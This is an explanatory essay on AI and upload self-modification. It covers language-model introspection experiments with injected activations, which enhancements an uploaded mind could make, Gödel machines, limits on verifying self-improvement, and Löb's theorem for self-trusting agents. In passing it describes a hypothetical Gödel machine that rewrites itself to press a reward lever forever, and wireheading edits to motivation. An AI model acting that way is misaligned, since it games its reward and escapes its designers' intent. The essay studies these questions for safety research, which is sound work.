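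Zhang and colleagues give several possible reasons in their review. A model's parameters would take up far more text than it can read at once. Each pass through its layers also allows only a limited amount of computation. A model can continue reasoning by writing out intermediate steps, but it is then working on its own words rather than its parameters. Zhang and colleagues also argue that a network could describe itself only approximately, because its parameters are numbers rather than symbols. This argument is less convincing, because a computer stores each parameter as a finite string of bits. A file can therefore hold an exact copy of the parameters, as it could of an upload's synapse strengths, although making sense of that file is harder.

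### What language models can report about their own states

A language model can produce a fluent description of its inner life because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, some of it about inner lives. To find out whether such a description is related to the model's actual state, an experimenter needs to know that state independently. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which the AI company Anthropic first published in 2025, solved this problem by putting a known state into the model.

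As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations when a model was about to answer a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average activations for other words. He used the difference as the model's representation of bread. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, added this representation to the activations in one layer, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what it was about. He counted a trial as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed to detect something before mentioning the word. If the word came first, the model could have worked out the answer by reading what it had just written.

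Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials across 50 words. Lindsey got this rate by using the most effective injection strength and a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's released models claimed to detect one. In one of the odder failures, the model denied noticing anything after an injection of "ocean", but added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections often made it ramble about the concept or produce gibberish. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that when a model describes what an injection felt like, it may be making up the details.

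In another experiment, the researchers inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense. When asked about the word, the model described it as an accident. When the researchers also added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state and not only on the transcript. But the researchers had altered that state, so the model incorrectly accepted a word it hadn't chosen.

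#### Noticing a disturbance and naming it

Lindsey's success rate combines detecting an injection with identifying it, and later work suggests that these are separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large models with public parameters. One of them, Qwen3-235B, reported an injection in 54 per cent of its coherent answers at the best layer, but named the right concept in at most 14 per cent at any layer. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". If the model could partly read the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have resembled that concept, but they did not. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models sense that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this to an influential account of human introspection, in which people notice something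 in their own processing and then make up an explanation.

Their controls also give some reason for caution. With the same kind of injection, Qwen sometimes claimed to feel as though it had hands, doing so in 29 per cent of answers at one setting. But in the layers they trusted most, it claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it agreed to anything absurd.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanisms that detect injected concepts in a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. Some features in the layers just after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model deny detecting anything. The model names the concept using mostly different mechanisms in later layers. Before its final stages of training, the model claimed to detect an injection about 40 per cent of the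 time, whether or not there was one. It learned to tell the difference only with training on comparisons between better and worse answers.

Training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activity that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 11 to 64 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7 per cent. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a similar effect in other public models, which usually denied an injection even though the probabilities they assigned to possible answers showed a trace of it. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no access to the state.

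#### Is it introspection?

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes whatever the question. Lindsey checked for this with unrelated questions and found no such effect in Claude, but it is a serious problem in small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found that injections into an eight-billion-parameter Llama model pushed it towards yes almost equally whether the question was about injections or about a plain falsehood.

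*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that the model's activations in Lindsey's trials were unusual exactly when someone had tampered with them, so a model that detected only unusualness would score as well as one that detected tampering. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody tampered with its activations. Four public models often reported tampering in these trials, even when instructed to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues could not test the larger Claude models that Lindsey used, which might do better.

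A perfect score at detecting injected activations would not show that a mind can examine its own thoughts, because a simple rule could achieve the same score by printing "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeded a limit. Such an alarm would still be useful to a mind that wanted to modify itself. It could signal that an edit had disturbed something, although the mind would need other methods to find out what.

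*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) shows that information about a model's internal state can be easy to find even when the model can't report it. The researchers gave a model nine short sentences, strongly disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to identify the sentence from the model's activations. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance, at 11 per cent. By the end of basic training, the model had reached 90 per cent. The probe beat chance even on an untrained network with random parameters, so success at this task doesn't require deep self-knowledge. The comparison slightly favours the probe, which learned from labelled examples that the model never saw. But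 an upload could use such instruments too, and might learn more about herself by studying her own data than by introspection.

#### The reportable part

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study of which internal states a model can put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues found the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. They averaged the effect over a thousand texts to separate a general readiness to use the word from its role in one sentence. Comparing the model's activations with these patterns gives a list of words the model is ready to say. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" appeared in the list before the model answered. When they swapped the soccer pattern for the rugby pattern,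 the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

Gurnee and colleagues then split the model's full representation of a concept into such word patterns and the remainder. The word patterns accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the representation. Swapping in another concept's word patterns put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, whereas swapping the remainder at equal strength did so in 5 per cent. Some difference was to be expected, because they had chosen the patterns for their effect on the model's words. But when they suppressed the patterns, the model struggled with more complex reasoning while still writing fluently, so the patterns do more than prepare the model's output. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it may miss other things the model could report.

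The gap between what a model does and what it can report also appears with preferences, which matter to a self-modifying mind. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices for a hundred fictitious characters. Each character gave different weights to five attributes, such as noise and price for a character buying a washing machine. The researchers set the weights at random, so the model could not infer them from common sense, and the training examples showed only the choices. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to state the weights.

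Partway through training, the model's choices already followed the hidden weights closely, with a correlation of 0.82 (1 would be a perfect match), but the weights it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with the ones its choices implied. After three times as much training, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe itself. By then the learned preferences depended on layers five or six places earlier in the network, and Atkinson and colleagues suspect that this made them available to the parts of the network that put things into words. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller model that had never learned to describe its preferences accurately, its reports became markedly more accurate. A mind that edited its own preferences might act on the new ones without being able to say what they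 were, depending on where in its network it had put them.

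## What an uploaded person could change

An upload could start changing herself long before she understood her brain, because some changes need almost no knowledge of it. The table lists changes by how much knowledge they need, from least to most. A module here is a part of the mind that specialises in one kind of processing, such as recognising faces.

| Change | What she must know | What could go wrong | Undoing it while keeping later memories |
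|---|---|---|---|
| Running faster | Nothing about the brain | She loses touch with slower people and ages mentally within weeks | Easy, but she has still lived the extra years |
| Altering simulated drug or hormone levels | Which cells the substance acts on, and how | Side effects, dependence, altered wishes | Easy, but habits formed in the meantime remain |
| Adding outside tools and memory | How to use them through her senses; for a direct link, the brain's own signals | Errors in the tool, and skills that fade from disuse | Easy for a separate tool, harder for a direct link |
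| Strengthening or enlarging a region | What limits the region, and what else depends on it | A hidden loss somewhere else | Hard once she has learned things with the altered region |
| Replacing a module | Which signals pass in and out, and what the module does with them | The new part misreads its neighbours or lacks memories the old one held | Hard once the neighbours have adapted to the new part |
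| Redesigning the whole | How the parts together produce thought | Faults nobody can trace, or a different person | Probably impossible |

An uploaded person could reverse any of these changes by returning to a snapshot saved beforehand. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of uploads, or "ems", Hanson (2016) expects that they could afford to save a copy at least every five minutes of subjective time. But a restored copy might repeat a failed experiment if she had no record of it. To remove a change and keep the memories she had formed since, she would have to find everything in her brain that the change had affected, and its effects would spread as she went on learning.

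### Changes that need little knowledge

Running faster is not self-modification in the sense used here, but it is the one gain that requires no neuroscience. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, notes that a mind running just 10 per cent faster gains more than a month each year. Larger gains depend on how well the work divides among processors. By a rule called Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a program can run in parallel, *n* processors speed it up by a factor of

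1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

If 95 per cent of an emulation could run in parallel, a hundred processors would make it about 17 times faster, and no number of processors could make it more than 20 times faster. Sotala suggests that spare processors might instead let a mind follow more trains of thought at once. An upload would have to alter its brain to do this, so this change is much further down the table.

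Running very fast also has drawbacks. Hanson calculates that an upload running at a thousand times human speed would find it natural to control a body about a millimetre tall, and could meet others in virtual reality without noticeable delays only if they were within about 15 kilometres. At that speed she would experience two centuries in about ten weeks, so her mind would become inflexible sooner in calendar time, and slowing down afterwards would not restore its flexibility.

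Sotala, drawing on earlier work by Carl Shulman, describes two possible remedies for tiredness. One is to save a snapshot of the upload when she is rested, and replace her with it whenever she tires. *Book Review: Age of Em*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives the example of a surgeon who sleeps for one night and then starts every shift from that morning's copy. This works for surgeons because they can often do without memories of the previous shift, but it would not work for a mathematician halfway through a proof. The other remedy is to edit out the neural effects of fatigue, which preserves the day's memories but requires knowing what those effects are for, and may do unexpected harm. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, warn of the same risk from drugs that reduce sleep, because sleep has poorly understood functions besides saving energy.

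Sotala also mentions that an upload could imitate the effects of drugs. The upload would need to know which receptors a drug acts on, and her emulation would have to include them, but she would not need to know how they change mood. She could confine the drug to one region and remove it instantly, neither of which is possible with a pill. The benefits might still be modest. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) describes stimulants such as methylphenidate as improving sustained focus while reducing relaxed, wandering thought and awareness of the surroundings.

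Simulated drugs or direct edits to her motivation could also change what she wants. Sotala warns of wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it is not. His example is an upload who escapes the stress of her friends' deaths by making herself believe they are still alive. The edit might be technically easy to reverse, but she might no longer see any reason to do so. She could guard against this by arranging beforehand for someone else to decide whether to restore her.

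Outside tools carry less risk because they do not alter her brain. Hanson expects uploads to keep audio-visual recordings of their lives, and an upload could search hers for a conversation she had forgotten. But a recording does not come to mind unprompted as a memory does, so she would have to suspect that it held something useful before she searched it. A direct link between the recordings and her brain could bring the right scene to mind at the right moment, but its designers would have to know how her brain represents her current situation and how it recalls a memory.

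### Why has evolution not already done it?

An uploaded person could enlarge a brain region by adding neurons to a file, but neurons added to an adult upload would start without any useful connections. People with larger brains do score somewhat better on tests of cognitive ability, but they grew up with those brains. The correlation is about 0.33 in the study that Bostrom and Sandberg cite, so brain size accounts for only about a ninth of the variation in scores.

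Bostrom and Sandberg propose a test for any such enhancement. If the change would be an improvement, why have people not already evolved to be that way? They wrote about biological people, but an upload starts with the same evolved brain. They accept three kinds of answer:

- Conditions have changed. A craving for sugar and fat helped when food was scarce and does harm when it is plentiful.
- People want something other than what natural selection favours. Anxiety and jealousy may have helped our ancestors to leave descendants, but people could reasonably want less of both.
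- Natural selection could not produce the change, or has not had time to. No animal could grow a silicon chip. Even a useful recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent needs about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it.

If none of these answers fits, the change probably has a drawback that nobody has noticed. Bostrom and Sandberg treat this as a reason for caution that good experimental evidence can outweigh. Even if one of the answers fits, the change may fail for other reasons.

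An upload could avoid two biological limits on brain size, energy use and the width of the birth canal. The human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and in newborns it accounts for about 60 per cent of metabolism. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head. An upload needs no food and has no skull, but she would still have to pay for computing. Hanson predicts that competition between copies will push almost all wages to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an upload. If so, a worker who doubled the size of her brain might not be able to afford to run it.

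Other limits come from the way the brain's circuits share their machinery, and an accurate emulation would reproduce them.

#### The mice that learned better

The NMDA receptor is a protein that helps brains learn. It sits on the receiving side of a synapse and opens fully only when a signal arrives while the receiving cell is already active. Calcium then flows in and starts the process that strengthens the synapse. The receptor's current fades three to four times more slowly when it contains a part called NR2B than when it contains the alternative, NR2A. Young animals have plenty of NR2B, but NR2A partly replaces it as they grow up.

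In *Genetic enhancement of learning and memory in mice* (1999), Tang and colleagues described mice engineered to make extra NR2B in the forebrain. The mice's synapses strengthened more readily, and the animals remembered places and frightening events better. Wang, Cui and colleagues found that extra NR2B also improved memory in rats, in *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression* (2009). Changing one component had apparently improved an evolved brain, which should prompt Bostrom and Sandberg's question.

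Part of the answer may be pain. *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain* (Zhuo, 2009), a review by a neuroscientist whose laboratory worked on the original experiments, reports that the mice responded normally to brief pain. But experiments published in 2001 showed that the mice reacted more strongly to lasting pain. After an injection of formalin, an irritant, they licked themselves more than ordinary mice did. The difference appeared in the last phase of the response, according to *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex*. When the researchers inflamed the animals' tissue with a different injection, the mice were unusually sensitive to touch one and three days later.

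The link also appears in ordinary animals. Inflammation raises the amount of NR2B in their anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in pain, and drugs that block NR2B there reduce the sensitivity to pain. A more active form of a protein called CREB also improves long-term memory in mice, and *Genetic enhancement of neuropathic and inflammatory pain by forebrain upregulation of CREB-mediated transcription* reports that it makes lasting pain worse. Learning and lasting pain both involve strengthening synapses, so a change that makes strengthening easier can increase both.

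Bostrom and colleagues cite the mice to support their test, and suggest that greater sensitivity to pain would have been a disadvantage for our ancestors. This is plausible, but the pain experiments don't show why adult brains contain less NR2B. More NR2B could have had some other disadvantage that nobody has tested for.

An upload who tried the same change on a copy of herself might well have approved it, because the copy would have passed tests of memory and of brief pain. Only an injury lasting hours or days would have exposed the problem. Once she knew about it, she would have options that the mice's designers lacked, such as adding NR2B to the hippocampus, which is important for memory, but not to the anterior cingulate cortex. She might also have no tissue to become inflamed, in which case the problem would matter less to her than to a mouse. But the mice also learned fear better, and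 lacking a body would not protect her from that effect.

### Replacing a module

Sotala points out that a designed AI could improve one of its algorithms by reading a paper about a better one and swapping it in. Between 1988 and 2003, better algorithms improved performance on one production-planning benchmark by a factor of about 43,000, and faster hardware contributed another factor of about 1,000, for a 43-million-fold improvement overall. But the programmers who wrote those algorithms knew exactly what problem they were solving, whereas an upload would first have to work out what problem a piece of her brain solves. Sotala accepts that this may make uploads harder to modify.

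Sotala also considers entirely new modules. One example, taken from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a "codic cortex" that would perceive computer code as the visual cortex perceives objects. Just as people see a blue cup as blue in both yellow and red light, someone with a codic cortex would see at a glance that two very different programs calculate the same series of numbers. Sotala expects a module specialised in making other modules to have a disproportionate effect, because improvements to it would benefit every later module.

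Years earlier, in an exchange with Billy Brown on the Extropians' mailing list, Yudkowsky had discussed how an upload might begin such work. Brown asked why anyone should worry about an uploaded human running out of control. As far as he knew, the brain was a huge mass of interconnected neural nets, perhaps with some step-by-step software running on top. He therefore thought a lone upload was unlikely to improve it much, and that there would be many other uploads by the time the first had finished his "first primitive neurohack".

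Yudkowsky (1999), in *>H: Upgrading*, thought the difficulty was even greater. He doubted that the brain contained any such layer of step-by-step software, and he expected its low-level workings to be incomprehensible to anyone without a mental module built for the purpose. Trying to follow them would be like trying to grasp the spirit of a painting by examining its pixels. But he thought an upload would get there eventually, and he described how he would go about it:

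1. Make backups, and operate on a duplicate rather than on himself.
2. Decode the signals that pass between modules and leave the insides of the modules alone, since the signals would presumably have a simpler format.
3. Use those connections to process a module's output further, to replace whole modules, or to add a new module for understanding neurons.
4. Reprogram the visual cortex, which researchers understand relatively well, to model neurons instead of light.
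5. With that new sense, look for modules that work by searching through possibilities, and give them more computing power.

He also rejected Brown's point about company. Computers have far more processing speed relative to their memory than brains do, so he thought a computer with enough memory to hold a brain would run it extremely fast. The first upload might live through days or years each second. At one day per second, she would have more than two centuries to study herself in one calendar day.

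Brown added that an AI modelled closely on the human brain would have the same trouble and improve more slowly than one with a rational design and a module for writing code. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that a rational design should also come with documentation, especially of its interfaces, so that people could build new modules even if they could not understand the old ones. He was not worried about uploads, because he thought uploading required such advanced technology that anyone who had it could more easily write a self-improving AI.

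Yudkowsky's plan avoids the hardest part of Brown's objection, because replacing a module through its interface requires much less knowledge than rewriting its internals. The plan depends on the brain having modules with fairly clean boundaries, and he conceded that the interfaces might not be simpler than the modules themselves. There was no evolutionary pressure to keep them simple, since no one was replacing the parts. The speed he assumed also looks optimistic, since the 2024 simulation at Fudan University ran far slower than a brain.

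The fourth step may be partly unnecessary. An upload's visual cortex is already good at finding patterns in pictures, so she could ask engineers to display her neurons' activity as pictures. That would give her some of the benefit without surgery, although she would not perceive a circuit as immediately as she perceives a face. The first step shifts the danger to the duplicate, who is also a person and would suffer if the operation failed.

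### How many useful changes are there?

Hanson expects uploads to find some improvements but not to keep finding large ones. In *The Age of Em* he argues that brains are complex and poorly understood, so nobody will be able to reorganise uploads usefully beyond "a limited set of tweaks". He took much the same view in 1994. The set need not be tiny, as one of his forecasts describes a time when a thousand useful tweaks are available. By then competition has driven wages down, and workers with the same tweaks as everyone else gain no advantage from them.

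A thousand tweaks could change an upload very little or enormously. If each raised her ability by 0.1 per cent and the gains multiplied, she would be about 2.7 times as able as before. At 1 per cent each, she would be about 21,000 times as able. Hanson's forecast of recognisably human workers therefore holds only if most of the tweaks are very small or overlap. Overlap seems likely, since ten ways of improving concentration would probably act on some of the same circuits, and the second would add less than the first. The NR2B mice suggest that side effects could also build up.

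Hanson would be wrong if some early tweaks made uploads much better at finding later ones, as Yudkowsky hoped his module for understanding neurons would, or if people came to understand the brain by the time uploading arrived or soon after. He assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when the first uploads appear. That now looks doubtful, because language models already do useful research while nobody has emulated even a fly. AI might help to decode a brain before anyone could run one. People might also make large gains without much understanding, by testing changes on many copies and keeping those that work.

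The brain might also divide into replaceable parts more neatly than Hanson supposes. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a later exchange on the Extropians' list, one participant pointed out that brain-machine interfaces can move a limb with a few hundred electrodes and some software, bypassing the spinal cord, the cerebellum and other structures that nobody has mapped cell by cell. The opposing participant compared the brain to old software that programmers struggle to renovate, and doubted that all the brain's parts were written in the same "language".

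The interfaces are evidence that engineers can bypass part of the brain without understanding it in detail. But these devices work near the brain's output, where the signals control a limb and engineers can see whether it moved correctly. A replacement for part of an upload's memory or judgement would be much harder to check, because nobody could observe the correct output directly. Engineers could compare the new module's signals with those of the old one, but a module that matched them exactly would not be an improvement. To approve one that differed, they would have to know which differences improved the upload's thinking.

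## Changing oneself only when a proof allows it

If engineers could prove beforehand that a new module was better, they would not have to judge it by its results. Such a proof is at least conceivable for a hand-designed program, because its designers can write down exactly what each instruction does and what the program is for. Nobody knows how to begin one for a brain. In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the new version is better. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formula of arithmetic can refer to itself.

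### How a Gödel machine works

The machine starts with a program *p* that has two parts. One part deals with the surroundings and can be any ordinary learning method, even a poor one. The other part searches for proofs. The designers also store a list of axioms, which are the statements that a proof may take for granted. They cover:

- how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- what the memory held at the start, including the program itself
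- what the designers assume about the surroundings, for instance that inputs follow one of a given set of probability distributions
- which inputs count as rewards, and what computing and acting cost
- the utility function
- the usual rules of arithmetic, probability and handling text

The technique behind quines lets the program contain its own description. The utility function is typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

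*u*(*s*, *Env*) = *E<sub>μ</sub>*[ *r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env* ]

Here *s* is the state of the machine, *Env* is the state of its surroundings, *r*(*t*) is the reward at the current time step, and *T* is the last step of the machine's lifetime. *E<sub>μ</sub>* is the average over the ways the surroundings might behave. The formula also accounts for the rewards the machine misses while it searches for proofs.

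The search then runs as follows:

1. The machine tries out small programs that write proofs, and gives shorter ones more time.
2. Such a program can add a line to its proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what some part of the memory currently contains. No invalid step can get in.
3. The same small program also writes a candidate for the rewrite, called *switchprog*.
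4. A checking routine looks at the last line of the proof. It has to state that running *switchprog* at a particular time would give higher utility than leaving *p* as it is.
5. If it does, and that time has not yet passed, *switchprog* takes control. It may rewrite any of the software, including the proof search, the axioms and the utility function.

Suppose *p* adds up the numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time, and *switchprog* would replace this with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2. A short proof shows that both give the same total for every *n*, and the axioms about the hardware show which takes less time. If the machine will use the routine often enough to make up for the time spent on the change, it can prove that switching is better without calculating the utility of either choice. Schmidhuber makes the same point about doubling the speed of part of the proof search.

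The machine could replace its utility function only if the replacement was an improvement according to the old one. It might also make itself stupid. If pressing one lever forever earned the most reward, the machine could prove that it should delete its proof search and press faster.

### What the optimality theorem promises

Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal", meaning that starting *switchprog* has higher utility than waiting for the search to produce an alternative later. The result holds for any utility function that designers can write down formally, assuming that the axioms are consistent. The machine can't make a small improvement when it should have waited for a large one, because the value of leaving *p* alone already includes every rewrite that *p* might find later.

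The theorem compares a rewrite only with waiting, not with every possible program. It also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite anything. If the machine finds no proof, it keeps running its original program.

Consistency is also too weak an assumption, since consistent axioms can still be false. If the designers misdescribed a memory chip, the machine could correctly deduce that a harmful rewrite was a good one. Mistakes about the machine's surroundings are even more likely. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that an agent based on proofs has to assume arbitrary prior probabilities for what it will observe, so its proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical estimates. Schmidhuber answers doubts of this kind by saying that axioms can express uncertainty and the machine can prove statements about expected rewards. But the expected rewards still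 depend on the probabilities the designers put in.

The search would also be extremely slow. Schmidhuber proves that if some proof-writing program needs *f* steps, his search needs at most a constant multiple of *f*. The constant is roughly one divided by the share of the search time this program receives. In a language with ten instructions, a program twenty instructions long would get a share of about 10<sup>−20</sup>, so the search could take 10<sup>20</sup> times as long as the program. Schmidhuber expects the machine to rewrite its search and shrink this constant, but the original search has to find that rewrite first.

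Zhang and colleagues claim that their self-improving program is equivalent to a Gödel machine and inherits its guarantee. They also observe that practical systems have replaced proof with statistical tests. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), for example, lets a language model rewrite its own code based on test scores.

### No test recognises every improvement

A machine that requires a proof before each change to itself will miss some real improvements. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test can approve every real improvement without also approving at least one bad change.

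Their test *V* reads the current program *p* and a candidate *q*, and always stops with a verdict of accept or reject. To keep things simple, they give a program a score of 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when its input is 0, and a score of 0 otherwise. Let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so that it scores 0. By the recursion theorem, there is a program *q* that can obtain its own text, run *V* on *p* and itself, and do the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

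- If *V* accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0, so *V* has accepted a program that is no better than *p*.
- If *V* rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1, so *V* has rejected a real improvement.

The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some programs score higher than others. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which established that no procedure can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. They add that the test still fails if it can make random choices and is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Keeping *V* secret may stop an opponent from writing *q*, but *q* still exists. They also checked their main theorems with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

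These limits don't rule out any particular improvement. If *V* rejects *q*, anyone can run *q* and watch it output 1. A different test could judge this *q* correctly, though it would fail on some other candidate. The summation formula is provably an improvement, no matter how many other cases are undecidable. Schmidhuber similarly replies to Rice's theorem that it concerns infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine will encounter only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

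Moser and colleagues also show that a test that requires proofs never approves a bad change, as long as its axioms are true, but must miss infinitely many good ones. To prove that *q* beats *p* by their score, one must prove that *p* never outputs 1. If *p* runs forever, watching it will never show this, and no fixed list of axioms is enough to prove every true statement of this kind.

Alternatively, the test can ignore whatever happens after a time limit. It can then run each of a finite number of candidates and compare their scores. The trick with *q* no longer works, because *q* would have to run the whole test and would therefore exceed the time limit.

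But a series of changes can pass a test with a time limit and still make the program worse. Suppose a program solves ten tasks, each too slowly to count, so it scores 0. The next version solves one task quickly and eight slowly, but can no longer solve the tenth. It scores 1, so the change passes. After five such changes, each speeding up one task and losing another, the program scores 5 but can solve only five tasks. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit, which would expose the loss.

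### Löb's theorem

Proofs run into a further difficulty when the candidate is itself a program that acts on proofs. The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be a formal system that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write *T* ⊢ *φ* for "*T* proves *φ*", and □*φ* for the statement, inside the system, that *T* proves *φ*. The theorem is:

If *T* ⊢ □*φ* → *φ*, then *T* ⊢ *φ*.

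In words, *T* can prove "if *φ* has a proof in *T*, then *φ* is true" only when it can prove *φ* itself. This is surprising, because people who use *T* believe this implication for every statement. If *T* could prove the implication for every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones.

The proof uses a sentence *L* that amounts to "if *T* proves this sentence, then *φ*". Suppose that *T* ⊢ □*φ* → *φ*.

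1. A proof of *L* would lead to a proof of *φ*. It would establish that □*L* implies *φ*, and *T* could confirm □*L* by checking the proof of *L*. Since *T* can follow this reasoning, *T* ⊢ □*L* → □*φ*.
2. Combining this with the assumption gives *T* ⊢ □*L* → *φ*.
3. That is exactly what *L* states, so *T* ⊢ *L*.
4. *T* can check the proof it has just found, so *T* ⊢ □*L*. By step 2, *T* ⊢ *φ*.

If *φ* is the false statement 0 = 1, then □*φ* → *φ* amounts to the claim that *T* is consistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

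The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on, become inconsistent once they allow sentences like *L*. It offers two replacements that avoid this.

### Why a program might reject its equal

Suppose a program controls the floodgates of a dam and opens a gate only if it has proved, in system *T*, that doing so will not flood the valley. It is considering handing over to a faster successor that also uses *T* and follows the same rule. Before handing over, it has to prove that the successor will never cause a flood.

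For any action *a*, it can read the successor's code and prove:

the successor does *a* → □Safe(*a*)

But it needs to prove:

the successor does *a* → Safe(*a*)

To conclude that an action *a* is safe because *T* proves it safe, the old program needs □Safe(*a*) → Safe(*a*). By Löb's theorem, *T* proves this only for actions that *T* can already prove safe. The old program would therefore have to find a proof for each of the successor's possible actions, which is the work the successor was meant to take over. The old program would act on any of the successor's proofs that it could read, but it can't approve in advance a program that will act on proofs it hasn't seen.

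Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine that edits its own source code has the same problem, because it cannot even confirm that its reasoning before the edit was sound. The machine also cannot avoid the problem by predicting everything its successor will do, since there would then be little point in having a cleverer one. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, follow Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in calling this the Vingean principle. A useful theory must explain how an agent can trust a successor whose choices it cannot foresee.

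Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine needs no separate safeguard for later generations, because a proof that a rewrite is useful already accounts for all the rewrites that follow from it. This is right if the machine has such a proof, but Löb's theorem gives a reason to expect that it often won't when the benefit of a rewrite depends on what the new version will later prove. The summation formula avoids this problem because the machine can prove directly what the new routine will output.

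### Ways round the obstacle

A strong formal system can prove that a weaker one is trustworthy, so each generation could reason in a weaker system than the one before. But every successor would then be able to prove less than its predecessor, and after finitely many generations there would be no weaker system left to use.

#### Successors of equal strength

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for "tiling" agents, which approve successors much like themselves, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found two ways to build an endless line of agents in which no generation's proof system falls below a chosen strength.

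In one construction, the systems are *T*<sub>0</sub>, *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and each trusts the proofs of the next. If this trust were unconditional, *T*<sub>0</sub> could turn its own proofs into proofs in *T*<sub>1</sub> by adding one to every number in them. It would then trust itself, which would make it inconsistent by Löb's theorem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore let *T<sub>n</sub>* trust its successor only if the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. The agents can check this for any particular *n* but cannot prove it for all *n* at once, so *T*<sub>0</sub> can no longer come to trust itself this way. As a side effect, *T*<sub>0</sub> proves that the condition fails for some *n*, and therefore that standard set theory is contradictory, a belief few people would want in a reasoner that makes decisions for them.

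The other construction uses an unknown number *k*, which works like a stock of trust. As long as *k* is above zero, an agent may accept what its system proves, but with *k* − 1 in place of *k*. An outside observer can take *k* to be as large as necessary, so it never has to reach zero. The agent never learns the value of *k*, and it's unclear what *k* could represent in the world. According to the abstract in the announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the work only partially addresses the underlying puzzles.

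*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests a more practical approach, in which the successor only searches for proofs and the old program checks each one before acting. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because *T* can always use an explicit proof, and checking a proof is usually far quicker than finding one. For a machine that modifies itself, this means forbidding changes to some of its source code. The drawback, as with Yampolskiy's fixed verifier, is that any mistake in the protected code is permanent.

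#### Probability instead of proof

An agent might do better to aim for confidence instead of certainty. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to reasoning with probabilities. The same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proposed a way for a system to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradicting itself. If the system gives a statement a probability strictly between two values, it is certain that the probability lies between them.

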